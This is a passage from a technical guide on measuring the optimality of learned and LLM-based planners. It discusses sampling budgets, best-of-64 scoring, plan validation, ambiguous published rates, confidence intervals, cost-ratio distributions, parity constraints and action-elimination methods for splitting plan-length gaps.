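where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 64 samples, three of them optimal, a batch of 16 contains an optimal plan 58% of the time. Averaging this number over all instances gives the optimality rate for 16 samples, with no need to assume that p is the same everywhere, and the evaluator can repeat the calculation for every k up to 64.

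The budget has to include the computing time for every sample. An optimal plan of 100 actions takes about 4,700 reasoning tokens at the rate Bohnet and colleagues measured, so 64 samples take about 300,000. At 100 tokens per second that is 50 minutes of computing, more than the half hour LAMA usually gets. Running the samples in parallel shortens the wait but uses 64 times the hardware.

Checking plans also takes time. Running VAL on all 64 plans is usually fast, but checking them for optimality is slow. If the evaluator stops sampling as soon as a plan reaches C*, the learned planner is using information that only the optimal solver could supply, so the solver's running time belongs in the planner's budget. A fair stopping rule uses only information a user would have, such as stopping after a fixed number of samples or after several samples in a row without a shorter plan.

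### Running each planner at several limits

The right budget depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Question | Budget | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| How good are the plans when time is ample? | Let each planner run until it stops improving | Optimality rate and gap |
| Which planner is better in the same time? | The same elapsed time for all, on stated hardware | Coverage and optimality rate at that time |
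| What does a solved task cost? | Whatever each planner normally uses | Money, energy or tokens per solved task |

Many published comparisons mix the first two questions. Bohnet and colleagues, for example, gave Gemini ample time and its competitors 60 seconds.

Comparing planners at one equal time limit isn't enough, because their ranking can depend on the limit. In the 2011 track for planners that use several processor cores, phsff had solved more tasks than AyAlsoPlan until 219 seconds, when both had solved 153. At 30 minutes AyAlsoPlan had solved 184 and phsff 163, so a three-minute limit would have ranked phsff higher.

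A practical choice is to run every planner at 1, 10, 60, 300 and 1,800 seconds and plot the optimality rate against the time limit on a logarithmic scale. Linares López and colleagues plot the number of solved tasks this way. The curve for a learned planner that writes one plan rises until the longest outputs have finished and then stays flat, while the curve for a planner that draws samples keeps rising as long as new samples bring shorter plans. The evaluator can also plot the rate against tokens or money to compare models that run on very different hardware.

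Using one long run to score a planner at several time limits saves computing time, but it works only if the planner's behavior doesn't depend on its limit. Gamer divided its time according to the limit, so its progress after 15 minutes of a 30-minute run doesn't show how it would do with a 15-minute limit. Language-model agents that know their time limit might adapt in the same way. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, tested six models at limits from 1/128 of the full time to half of it. On the tasks that allowed a direct comparison, runs given half the time scored about the same as full-length runs stopped halfway. That comparison was exploratory and didn't use planning tasks, so an evaluator should check that the two methods agree on a few planning instances before relying on a single long run.

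The resources used per solved task are the total resources used across all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. On the interleaved Harvest instances, Gemini made 50 attempts and produced 18 valid plans, 5 of them optimal, which is 2.8 attempts per valid plan and 10 per optimal plan.

The time and money spent once on building a planner need to be spread over the instances that use it. *GenePlan* (2026) uses a language model to write a planner once for each domain, at an average cost of $1.82 with GPT-4o, and the resulting program then takes 0.49 seconds per plan. If writing the planner takes T_gen seconds and the planner is faster than Fast Downward on every instance, it makes up for the writing time after T_gen divided by the seconds saved per instance. With two hours of writing and a saving of 20 seconds, that is 360 instances. The training time of a fine-tuned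 model such as PlanGPT should be counted in the same way.

An experiment report should give the processor, the number of cores, the memory, and the type and number of GPUs. It should also say whether the time limit applies to processor time summed over all cores or to elapsed time. For a language model, it should give the exact version, the sampling settings, the token limit, the number of samples and the tokens used, including hidden reasoning tokens. The evaluator also needs a rule for retries. Corrêa and colleagues repeated a run only after a network or rate-limit error. The evaluator should count a retry after an invalid plan as a second sample.

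## Checking plans and computing the optimality rate

A learned planner returns text, so to compute an optimality rate, the evaluator extracts the actions from each output, replays them from the initial state, and compares the plan's cost with the optimal cost C*.

### From text to outcome

Extraction can go wrong because models add commentary, number their steps or merge two actions into one phrase such as "move b1 to the table". Valmeekam and colleagues ask for one action per line and a marker at the end of the plan, so their program can ignore any remarks that follow. A program can match each line against a template or take the verb as the action and the nouns as its objects. Taking the nouns in order is risky, because the program would read "onto the red block, stack the orange one" as an instruction to stack red on orange.

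Valmeekam and colleagues mark an instance as incorrect if the parser can't extract a plan. This is the right score, but the evaluator should count such cases separately and read a sample of them, since parser errors and planner errors lower the score in the same way. The parser may translate notation, but it shouldn't add, remove or reorder actions. If an answer contains several candidate plans, a rule chosen in advance should pick one, such as the last complete plan. Picking the best one would give the planner extra attempts.

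The evaluator then replays each extracted plan with VAL, and each falls into one of four classes. The examples use the four-block instance, where b1 is on b4, b4 is on b2, and the goal is to have b2 on b1 and b4 on b3.

| Outcome | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal | Some action's preconditions fail | Unstacks b4 while b1 is still on top of it |
| Legal but short of the goal | Every action is legal, but the last state lacks a goal fact | Stops after b4 is on b3, with b2 still on the table |
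| Valid but too long | The goal holds at the end, and the cost is above C* | The eight-action table-first plan |
| Optimal | The goal holds at the end, and the cost equals C* | The six-action plan |

The goal must hold in the plan's last state. A plan that reaches the goal and then lifts b2 off b1 again fails, even though all its actions are legal. An evaluator could cut such a plan off where the goal first holds, but would have to apply the same rule to every planner and report it.

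For an illegal plan, the position of the first illegal action and the unmet precondition are worth recording, because a plan that fails at action 3 of 100 points to a different weakness in the planner than one that fails at action 97.

Pallagani and colleagues divided Plansformer's invalid plans differently. They call a plan "failed" if all of it is an impossible sequence of actions, and "incomplete/wrong" if it is partly correct. They found that 0.19% of the outputs were failed and 16.18% were incomplete or wrong. They take the near absence of failed plans as evidence that the model understands how to generate valid action sequences, but this evidence is weak, because a plan with one illegal action among many legal ones would count as incomplete or wrong, as would a legal plan that stops too early.

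It is just as important to distinguish valid plans from optimal ones. *Fast and Precise* (2022) describes AdaSubS, a search program guided by neural networks, and compares its Sokoban solutions on 600 boards with shortest solutions from breadth-first search. AdaSubS found an optimal solution on 7% of the boards, and its solutions were on average 15 steps longer than optimal. The solve rate alone would not have shown this gap.

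### Judging plans by cost, not by text

Checking whether the planner's text matches the optimal solver's plan, instead of replaying the planner's plan, usually underestimates the planner, because an instance can have a huge number of optimal plans. With the twelve blocks in six towers of two, where the goal is to turn every tower upside down, an optimal plan moves each block exactly once. The only constraint on the order is that the top block of a tower moves before the bottom one, so there are 12!/2⁶, or 7,484,400, optimal plans. A planner that always returned one of them at random would have an optimality rate of 100% but would almost never match the solver's text.

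The same thing happens in published examples. *UniDomain* (Ye, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning system for household robots. In one of its tasks, eight numbered blocks stand in a single tower, in the order 1, 5, 7, 6, 2, 8, 4, 3 from top to bottom. The goal is two towers, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 2, 4, 6, 8, also listed from top to bottom. The system returned a 24-action plan, which is optimal. All eight blocks have to move, and blocks 1, 5, 6 and 2 have to move twice, because each belongs on a block that starts beneath it and also has to move. Any plan therefore needs at least twelve moves, or 24 actions. The system's plan temporarily puts block 6 on block 5. Putting it on the table instead would change the plan's text but not its length.

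Exact matching is a reliable test of optimality only when the optimal plan is unique. *SokoBench* (2026) uses Sokoban maps that are a single corridor, so each has one optimal solution, and an answer is optimal exactly when it matches that solution character for character. Its partial-credit score is harder to defend. An answer with three correct moves out of four scores 0.75, while any answer longer than the reference scores 0. A plan that solves the puzzle but wastes two moves therefore scores lower than one that stops one push short of the goal.

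Measures of text overlap, borrowed from machine translation, are even worse. Pallagani and colleagues report BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that an output shares with a reference text. OpenAI's Codex scored 0.36, far ahead of the other models that hadn't been fine-tuned for planning, but only 0.15% of its plans were valid. BLEU also misranks Plansformer's four versions. The Blocksworld version had the highest share of optimal plans but came third on BLEU, at 0.90, behind Towers of Hanoi at 0.95 and Grippers at 0.92.

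Lehnert and colleagues used exact matching in their maze experiments with a version of A* that always breaks ties the same way. A response counted as correct only if it reproduced the entire output of A*, which for most of their models included a record of the search thousands of tokens long. One wrong token in that record made the response incorrect even if the final path was the shortest. Exact matching is a good test of how faithfully a model imitates an algorithm, but it can underestimate the optimality rate and cannot overestimate it.

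### Two rates and two denominators

Once every attempt has an outcome, the evaluator can compute two different rates:

optimality rate = optimal plans / instances attempted

optimality among valid plans = optimal plans / valid plans

The share of all instances solved optimally equals coverage multiplied by the share of valid plans that are optimal. The two shares are easy to confuse in published results, such as Plansformer's from 2022. Pallagani and colleagues write that in Driverlog, a domain about delivering packages by truck, the model "achieves 76.56% valid plans, out of which 52.61% are optimal". Read literally, 52.61% is a share of the valid plans, so Plansformer solved only 40.3% of the instances optimally. If it is a share of all instances, then 68.7% of the valid plans were optimal.

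| Domain | Valid | "Optimal" | Share of valid plans, if 'Optimal' is out of all instances | Share of all instances, if 'Optimal' is out of valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90.04% | 88.44% | 98.2% | 79.6% |
| Towers of Hanoi | 84.97% | 82.58% | 97.2% | 70.2% |
| Grippers | 82.97% | 69.47% | 83.7% | 57.6% |
| Driverlog | 76.56% | 52.61% | 68.7% | 40.3% |

The Codex results show that the table reports both valid and optimal plans as shares of all test instances. Codex has 0.15% valid plans and 0.15% optimal plans. With 3,600 test instances in each of four domains, 0.15% is about 22 valid plans. If only 0.15% of those were optimal, that would be a thirtieth of a plan, so the figures make sense only if both are shares of all instances and every valid plan is optimal. The text also mentions a "20% difference between valid and optimal plans" for Driverlog, where the table's figures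 differ by 24 points. Subtracting one figure from the other is meaningful only if both have the same denominator.

Plansformer's optimality rate in Driverlog was 52.61%. The paper's headline result, a Towers of Hanoi model with "97% valid plans, out of which 95% are optimal", has the same ambiguity, but it matters less there. The optimality rate is 95% if that figure is a share of all plans, which is the correct reading, and 92% if it is a share of valid plans, which is the literal one.

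Reporting counts avoids the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues report that GPT-4 generated a valid Blocksworld plan in 206 of 600 cases and a lowest-cost plan in 198 of 600. Dividing 198 by 206 would still be a mistake, because the counts come from separate tests with different prompts, and only the second prompt mentioned costs and asked for the cheapest plan. The results don't include the number of valid plans in the second test, so GPT-4's optimality rate among valid plans is unknown.

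### One answer or the best of 64

Searchformer (2024) is the best-known example of a high optimality rate that depends on many samples. Lehnert and colleagues trained the model on A* search records, then had it generate 32 outputs for each training puzzle. If the shortest output ended in an optimal plan and was shorter than the original training example, it replaced that example. They then trained the model further on the new data. After three rounds, the search records that led to optimal plans averaged 3,094 tokens, compared with 4,222 for A*.

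Lehnert and colleagues tested the models on 200 Sokoban puzzles. They drew 64 outputs per puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved optimally if any of them contained an optimal plan. They also report what share of all outputs was valid or optimal.

| Model | Single output valid | Single output optimal | At least one of 64 optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra rounds | 58.5% | 56.3% | 90.8% |
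| After round 1 | 64.8% | 62.2% | 93.5% |
| After round 2 | 65.7% | 62.4% | 93.4% |
| After round 3 | 64.5% | 60.1% | 93.7% |

The final model's 93.7% is therefore the score of a system that draws 64 samples from the model, checks them with a validator and picks the shortest valid plan. The model gives an optimal plan about 60% of the time when it is queried once. Both figures are legitimate, but only the 60% is comparable with the score of a planner that gives one answer per instance.

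The two criteria also diverged in the last round of training, when the best-of-64 score rose slightly but the share of single outputs that were optimal fell from 62.4% to 60.1%. The share of valid but overlong plans was 4.4%, up from 2.2% before the first round. A user who can draw only a few samples might prefer the model from round 2.

For about 6% of the puzzles, none of 64 outputs was an optimal plan. Lehnert and colleagues found that the models need more samples on puzzles where A* needs more search.

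### Optimal within K actions

Some studies also count plans that are nearly optimal. Ye and colleagues define an optimality rate with a tolerance K:

OR(K) = (1/N) · (number of tasks with 0 < c ≤ C* + K),

where c is the plan's cost and N is the number of tasks attempted. OR(0) is the ordinary optimality rate. Their system has a language model describe each task in PDDL and then passes it to a classical planner, so it isn't a learned planner in the strict sense, but the measure works for any planner.

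On 100 household tasks, the system succeeded on 85% and was optimal on 83% at a tolerance of K = 0. At most two of its successful plans were too long, so raising the tolerance to K = 1 or K = 2 could lift its optimality rate to no more than 85%. The tolerance matters much more for the competing methods. ISR-LLM, which has a language model write and repair its own plans, had the highest success rate among them, but at K = 0 its optimality rate only matched that of a method that prompts a model to reason step by step.

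The formula does not check validity separately, so it excludes failed attempts only if the script records them with a cost of 0. If the script records the actual length instead, an illegal plan with two actions will count as optimal.

A fixed K is more lenient on short plans than on long ones, and its effect also depends on the domain. Blocksworld plans that start and end with an empty hand have even lengths, so OR(1) equals OR(0) there. A percentage tolerance, such as 10% above C*, treats long and short plans more evenly, but it allows no extra actions when the optimal plan has only six.

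A small tolerance is most useful when planners don't share the same actions. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, their system takes the lid off a pot in one action, while a competitor uses two, "pick up the lid" and "put the lid on the table." Ye and colleagues had a language model judge each plan and human experts confirm the verdict, so the results depend heavily on how those judges count actions. When all the planners work from the same PDDL files, the plan costs are exact, and the strict rate at K = 0 should come first in the results.

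### Averaging over domains

The choice between weighting every instance equally and weighting every domain equally, which reversed the ranking of Scorpion and Complementary2, affects optimality rates in the same way as coverage. PlanBench, for example, has 600 Blocksworld instances and 285 from Logistics. Suppose two planners have these numbers of optimal plans:

| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
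| Blocksworld, 600 instances | 360 (60%) | 270 (45%) |
| Logistics, 285 instances | 57 (20%) | 114 (40%) |
| Every instance equal | 47.1% | 43.4% |
| Every domain equal | 40.0% | 42.5% |

Planner A scores higher if every instance counts equally, because two thirds of the instances come from Blocksworld, but Planner B does if both domains count equally. For a claim about planning in general, equal weight per domain is usually better, since the domain sizes of 600 and 285 instances reflect how many somebody chose to generate. For a particular application, the weights should match how often each kind of task comes up.

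Pallagani and colleagues tested 3,600 instances in every domain, so their overall optimality rate of 73.27% is the same whether it is calculated over all instances or as the mean of the domain rates. The rate for each domain should still appear next to the average, because it was 88% in Blocksworld and 53% in Driverlog.

### How precise a rate is

A test set is a sample from the instances that a generator could produce, and another sample would give a slightly different rate. The usual way to express this is a 95% interval. For a share p out of n independent instances, the Wilson interval is

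( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96.

For Searchformer's 93.7% on 200 puzzles, the Wilson interval is centred at 92.9% with a margin of 3.4 points, so it runs from about 89% to 96%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 90% to 97%, but it is unreliable when p is near 0 or 1. For a planner that is optimal on 20 instances out of 20, it gives an interval of zero width, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

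Lehnert and colleagues report an error of ±1.6 points on the 93.7%. They trained each model three times and tested every copy on the same 200 puzzles, so this error measures how much the result varies between training runs. The interval of 89% to 96% instead reflects the uncertainty from which puzzles happened to be in the test set.

When some optimal costs are unknown, the confidence interval should account for that uncertainty too. In the earlier example with 100 instances, bounds on C* placed the optimality rate between 60% and 70%. The interval should then run from the lower end of the interval for 60% to the upper end of the interval for 70%, which is roughly 50% to 78%.

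Two planners tested on the same instances need a paired comparison, because their confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is real. Suppose planner A is optimal on 8 more instances out of 200 than planner B. If A alone was optimal on 12 instances and B alone on 4, a split at least that uneven would happen about 8% of the time between equally good planners. If A alone was optimal on 8 and B alone on none, it would happen less than 1% of the time. The optimality rates differ by four points in both cases, so the rates alone are not enough for this test. Publishing every planner's outcome on every instance lets readers run it themselves.

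### Repeated samples are not new instances

Drawing 64 outputs for each of 200 puzzles gives 12,800 outputs, but they are not independent, because outputs for the same puzzle tend to succeed or fail together. Using n = 12,800 in the formula would therefore give a margin that is far too small, about 0.8 points for the 60.1% of single outputs that were optimal. Drawing more outputs per puzzle also gives no information about puzzles outside the test set.

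If k samples come from each of n instances, they are worth about

nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent answers, where ρ is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between instances. If ρ is 0, every sample counts in full. If ρ is 1, each instance always succeeds or always fails, and 12,800 outputs are worth no more than 200.

Searchformer's published rates give a rough lower limit on ρ. The model produced no optimal plan in 64 outputs for about 6.3% of the puzzles, and on the rest an average of 64% of its outputs were optimal. The variance between those two groups alone is about 0.024, a tenth of the total variance of 0.601 × 0.399. With ρ = 0.1, the 12,800 outputs are equivalent to about 1,750 independent ones, and the margin of error is 2.3 points. The true margin is probably wider, because the puzzles that the model sometimes solved surely also differ in difficulty. The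 2.3-point drop between the second and third rounds of training is therefore no bigger than the margin on either rate, and only a puzzle-by-puzzle comparison could show whether it is real.

The evaluator can avoid estimating ρ by computing the share of optimal outputs for each instance and treating those shares as the data. The margin is then 1.96 times the standard deviation of the shares, divided by √n, where n is the number of instances.

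*SokoBench* averages accuracy over repeated runs and over rotated copies of each map. The rotations test whether a model does better on horizontal corridors than on vertical ones, but a rotated corridor is still the same puzzle, so the confidence interval should be based on the number of different maps.

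## Describing the distribution of plan-length gaps

The optimality rate ignores how far a plan exceeds C*, so a planner that wastes two actions on every instance and one that doubles the length of every plan both score 0%. *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark for planning under temporal constraints, also loses this information. Its verifier has the optimal cost of each problem and the length of the model's plan, but it only labels the plan invalid, suboptimal or optimal. An evaluator can use the same two numbers to record the gap between them as well.

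### Extra actions or a ratio

The gap, L − C*, counts extra actions, while the cost ratio, L/C*, measures plan length relative to the optimum. Bohnet and colleagues define "optimality gap" as (L − C*)/C*, which is the cost ratio minus 1, so readers need to check which definition a study uses.

The gap is a good measure of waste that doesn't depend on plan length, such as one unnecessary lift and release at the end. The ratio would make a planner that always wastes these two actions look better on longer instances, even though the mistake is the same.

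The ratio of plan length to optimal length is a suitable measure when waste builds up as plans get longer. On the interleaved Harvest instances, Gemini 3 Pro's gap grew from 26 actions with 8 towers to 64 with 20, but the ratio was about 1.3 in both cases. Bohnet and colleagues suspect that the model switches to a less efficient way of clearing the towers when each one holds two targets, which would explain why the waste grows with the number of towers.

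The ratio also doesn't show how much time a plan wastes. If a robot needs ten seconds per action, a 12-action plan wastes 20 seconds when the optimal plan has 10 actions, and a 48-action plan wastes 80 seconds when the optimal plan has 40, but both have a ratio of 1.2. Reporting the wasted time alongside the ratio takes one extra column.

### Eight plans and several averages

Suppose planner A returns valid plans for eight instances.

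| C* | L | Gap | L/C* | C*/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 24 | 4 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 40 | 10 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 44 | 4 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 40 | 80 | 40 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

Planner B's plans for the same instances are all 20% longer than optimal, with 12, 12, 24, 24, 36, 36, 48 and 48 actions. Which planner is better depends on the summary statistic.

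| Summary | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality rate | 37.5% | 0% |
| Mean gap | 7.5 | 5 |
| Median gap | 3 | 5 |
| Mean of L/C* | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| Total length / total optimum | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| 1 / mean of C*/L | 1.17 | 1.20 |

Planner A's mean gap is more than twice its median gap because one plan accounts for 40 of its 60 extra actions. Without that plan, the mean gap would be 2.9 actions.

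The last three rows average the same eight ratios with different weights. The mean of L/C* gives each instance a weight of 12.5%. Dividing the total length by the total optimum weights each ratio by C*, so an instance with an optimum of 40 counts four times as much as one with an optimum of 10. Planner A's doubled plan is on one of the longest instances, so its weight rises from 12.5% to 20%. The inverse of the mean of C*/L weights each ratio by C*/L, so a plan counts for less the longer it is relative to the optimum. The doubled plan has half the weight of an optimal one, about 7%.

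The three summaries differ more when the worst plan is further from optimal. If planner A's last plan had 400 actions instead of 80, the mean of L/C* would rise from 1.23 to 2.23 and the ratio of totals from 1.30 to 2.90. The inverse of the mean of C*/L would rise only from 1.17 to 1.24, because a single plan's C*/L can't fall below zero. The ratio of totals is the right summary for someone who has to carry out every action of every plan. The mean of L/C* describes a typical instance if no plan is extremely long, and the mean of C*/L is safer if some are.

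The mean of C*/L can often be calculated from published tables. *A complementary study on PlanGPT* scores each plan by dividing the lowest cost that any of three planners found by the plan's own cost, and gives a failure a score of 0. In Driverlog, PlanGPT's average score is 0.53 and its coverage is 80%. Dividing the score by the coverage gives 0.66 for the valid plans alone, and the inverse of that is 1.51. The same calculation gives 1.03 in Blocksworld. PlanGPT's valid plans therefore cost about 3% more than the best known plans in Blocksworld and about 50% more in Driverlog. The true ratio in Driverlog could be higher, because A* solved only 30% of the tasks and the best known plans for the others may not be optimal.

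Dividing the average score by coverage can also expose errors. In Zenotravel, A* has an average score of 0.67 and a coverage of 61%, which implies an average of about 1.10 on the problems it solved. This is impossible because no plan can score more than 1.

### Showing every ratio at once

Any single average leaves out most of the distribution. Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, propose a curve that keeps all of it. For plan costs, the height of the curve at a ratio τ is

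ρ(τ) = (number of instances with L/C* ≤ τ) / (number of instances attempted).

The curve starts at the optimality rate, since only optimal plans have a ratio of 1. It ends at the planner's coverage, because failed instances are included in the denominator but never fall within any ratio. Planners A and B solve all eight instances, so both curves end at 100%.

| Ratio at most | Planner A | Planner B |
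|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 50% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 75% | 100% |
| 1.34 | 87.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |

The curves for planners A and B cross at a ratio of 1.2. Planner A is the better choice for someone who needs plans within 10% of the optimal length, and planner B is better for someone who can't tolerate a plan more than 20% longer than optimal.

Dolan and Moré developed the curve for computing times, dividing each solver's time by the fastest solver's time on the same problem. For plan costs, C* is a better divisor than the lowest cost found by the compared planners, because that lowest cost can change whenever another planner is added.

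Dolan and Moré show that changing the result on one of n problems moves the curve by at most 1/n at any point, so one bad plan has a limited effect. If planner A's last plan had 400 actions, its curve would be an eighth lower between the ratios 2 and 10 and the same everywhere else. The mean can still be read from the plot, because for a planner that solves every instance, the area between the curve and the 100% line equals the mean of L/C* minus 1. That area is 0.23 for planner A's actual plans.

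Quantiles are a more compact alternative. Planner A's median ratio is 1.15, and its worst is 2. On a large test set, the median, 90th percentile and maximum together give a fair idea of the distribution, but a comparison based on one quantile can mislead. In Dolan and Moré's test of four optimization programs, LOQO had a lower median time ratio than MINOS (1 versus 2.4) but a higher third quartile (13.9 versus 4.3).

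A plot of the gap against C*, with one point per instance, shows which instances have the large gaps, which the curve and the quantiles do not. Planner B's points lie on a straight line through the origin, as any planner's do if its ratio is constant. The points of a planner that always uses two extra actions would lie on a horizontal line. Planner A's gaps are 0 and 2 at C* = 10, 0 and 4 at C* = 20, 0 and 10 at C* = 30, and 4 and 40 at C* = 40. Its largest gap grows faster than C*, which suggests that its plans would be even worse on instances with longer optimal plans, although two points per length are weak evidence.

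The plot should also mark each failure, for example along its top edge. In the Grand Challenge series, all 16 of Gemini's valid plans have a gap of zero, and Bohnet and colleagues describe a "binary shift from perfect optimality to complete failure" as the instances grow. Without the 17 failures, the plot would show only a flat line at zero.

### An interval from resampling

The mean ratio of planner A depends heavily on one plan, so a different sample of instances could give a very different mean. The bootstrap estimates how much the mean would vary between samples. The evaluator draws eight instances at random from the eight in the test set, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. Each instance keeps its own C* and L. The evaluator computes the mean ratio of the drawn instances, does this 10,000 times, and sorts the results. The 250th and 9,750th values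 are the ends of a 95% interval.

For planner A, this interval runs from about 1.06 to 1.47. It extends farther above the mean of 1.23 than below it because about a third of the resamples leave out the doubled plan and about a quarter contain it at least twice. The same procedure works for the median gap, the ratio of totals or any point on a performance profile, without a separate formula for each.

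To compare two planners, the evaluator should draw sets of instances, compute both planners' results on each set and record the difference. Planner B's ratio is 1.2 on every instance, so the interval for A's mean ratio minus B's runs from about −0.14 to 0.27. Eight instances are too few to show which planner has the lower mean ratio.

The resampling should follow the way the evaluator built the test set. If the test set has a fixed number of instances from each domain, each resample should too. If a planner has several samples per instance, the evaluator should keep them together when drawing that instance. The bootstrap still can't account for a kind of failure that is missing from the test set. If one plan in a thousand is ten times too long, a test with 50 instances will probably contain no such plan, and the interval will be misleadingly narrow.

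### Gaps that cannot occur

In the 8-puzzle, eight numbered tiles slide around a 3 × 3 board with one blank cell. The solutions of a given board either all have an even number of moves or all have an odd number. This is because each move shifts the blank to a cell of the other color when the board is colored like a chessboard. The board and the goal fix the cells where the blank starts and ends, so every solution has an even number of moves if those cells have the same color and an odd number if they don't. The smallest possible gap above zero is therefore 2.

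Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested four language models on the 8-puzzle and printed two of the boards. A model solved one of them in 15 moves. The blank on that board starts directly above its goal cell, so every solution has an odd number of moves. The tiles' distances from their goal cells add up to 11, which is a lower bound on the number of moves. The optimum must be 11, 13 or 15, and the model's gap is 4, 2 or 0. On the other board, the blank starts three steps from its goal cell, so every solution also has an odd number of moves. A model answered with 18 moves, which an evaluator could reject without replaying them. The replay did find an illegal move.

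Parity can also help check a published table. GPT-5-Thinking, with repeated attempts and feedback, solved 34 puzzles in an average of 48.91 moves, while the average optimum was 21.03. Multiplying by 34 gives totals of 1,663 and 715 moves, a gap of 948. The total gaps for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini are 98 and 84. All three gaps are even, and an odd one would have meant a counting error. The totals also show that GPT-5-Thinking used 2.33 times as many moves as necessary overall, although the mean of the individual ratios can't be recovered from the averages. No 8-puzzle board needs more than 31 moves, so GPT-5-Thinking's average solution was longer than the longest optimal one. Schepanowski and Ling told the models that any valid solution was acceptable, so these gaps don't show how short the solutions would have been if the models had tried to minimize their length.

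Parity makes some tolerances uninformative. All solutions to a given sliding puzzle have lengths of the same parity, so no plan can be exactly one action longer than optimal. The share of plans "optimal within one action" therefore always equals the optimality rate, and a table with both columns would seem to show that the planner's misses are never small. The smallest useful tolerance is two actions.

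In a maze on a square grid where each step goes up, down, left or right, the lengths of any two paths between the same cells differ by an even number, so every gap is even. No single plan in such a domain can have a gap of 3, and Planner A's median gap of 3 is only the midpoint between a gap of 2 and a gap of 4. In Blocksworld, if the optimal plan ends with an empty hand, a gap of 1 means that the planner finished with an unnecessary lift.

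### Careless gaps and strategic gaps

Two plans with a gap of 8 can be too long for different reasons. One might contain eight unnecessary actions, while the other might need all of its actions but take a roundabout route to the goal. An evaluator can tell them apart by deleting any unnecessary actions and measuring the gap again.

Nakhost and Müller (2010), in *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search*, describe a simple algorithm for removing unnecessary actions from a plan. It goes through a valid plan in order, deleting one action at a time along with every later action whose preconditions no longer hold as a result. If the remaining actions still reach the goal, the shorter plan replaces the old one. If not, the algorithm restores the actions it just deleted and tries the next one. The running time grows with the square of the plan's length, and in their tests an average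 run took less than a second.

If R is the length of the plan after the deletions, the gap splits into two parts:

L − C* = (L − R) + (R − C*).

The first part is the careless gap, and the second is the strategic gap. In the eight-action table-first plan for the small Blocksworld instance, deleting the put-down of b4 leaves b4 in the hand, so the pick-up that follows is no longer legal and the algorithm drops it too. The remaining six actions form an optimal plan, so the whole gap of 2 is careless.

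In another instance, the top blocks of four towers have to move onto four single blocks. The table-first rule puts all four top blocks on the table and then stacks them in the same order, which takes 16 actions where eight are enough. If the algorithm deletes the first put-down, the hand is still full when it has to lift the second block, and the plan fails. Every other deletion also makes the plan fail, so R stays at 16 and the whole gap of 8 is strategic. Both plans come from the same rule, so the split describes what is wrong with a plan and is only indirect evidence of how the planner produced it.

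Nakhost and Müller's algorithm can miss some careless actions because it accepts the first deletion that works. *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) gives a five-action plan where this happens. The example uses three abstract variables, which can be replaced by three lamps that start off and must all be on at the end. The plan turns on lamps 1 and 2 together, turns both off, turns on lamp 1, turns on lamp 3, and turns on lamp 2. The algorithm deletes the first action, which makes the second impossible, so it deletes that too and keeps the last three. Keeping only the first and fourth actions would also have worked, with two actions instead of three.

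Finding the shortest plan obtainable by deleting actions from a given plan is NP-hard, but often feasible in practice. Salerno and colleagues recast the problem as a planning task in which the planner either keeps or skips each action of the original plan, and solve it with A*. With 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each plan, their best version succeeded on 683 of 700 plans, some of them thousands of actions long.

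Their results also give an idea of how much redundancy is normal. The 700 plans came from planners set to find any plan as fast as possible. On average, about 4% of the actions in LAMA's plans were redundant, compared with 12% for Madagascar and 23% for YAHSP3. LAMA's share rose to 18% in Barman, a drink-mixing domain. If a learned planner trains on such plans, its training data will contain many redundant actions, which the evaluator can count by running the same test on the training plans.

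Deletion helps some planners far more than others. Nakhost and Müller found that in the Satellite domain, it raised the total satisficing score of Arvand, a planner based on random exploration, from 5.0 to 16.1. The total for the heuristic planner FF rose only from 33.9 to 34.6. Any waste in FF's plans was mostly of a kind that deletion doesn't remove.

Nakhost and Müller's second method can shorten a plan by replacing actions as well as deleting them. It explores a limited number of states around each state in the plan, then finds the lowest-cost route through the explored states. Alternating this search with deletion raised Arvand's score in Satellite to 33.6, almost the same as FF's original score. An evaluator can use the method to divide the strategic gap further, into detours that a local search can fix and detours that require a different overall plan.

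The learned planner's own score should still use the original length L. Neither method needs to know C*, so a user could run them on every plan. The results with this extra step are also worth reporting, but in a separate row, because they describe the planner and the repair program together.

### Averaging the lengths of invalid plans

All the measures above apply only to valid plans. An invalid plan can have any length, so including it in an average can make a planner that often fails look efficient. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, compared nine language models with Fast Downward on 93 problems from five domains. They averaged plan length over every plan a model wrote, including invalid ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged 16.69 actions and Fast Downward 39.56, but Claude solved only 42% of the problems, while Fast Downward solved 98%.

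The results for individual domains explain the difference.

| Domain | Problems | Solved by Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude's average length | Fast Downward's average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 20 | 100% | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Blocks | 20 | 45% | 19.6 | 26.9 |
| Satellite | 20 | 45% | 23.6 | 40.0 |
| Tidybot | 19 | 5% | 14.8 | 39.5 |
| Barman | 14 | 0% | 14.6 | 98.7 |

In Elevator, where Claude solved every problem, the two averages are almost the same. In Barman it solved none, and its plans broke a rule after an average of 3.9 actions. Barman and Tidybot together account for more than three quarters of the difference in total length, and Claude solved one of their 33 problems. Claude's average is low mostly because its failed plans stopped long before they could have reached the goal.

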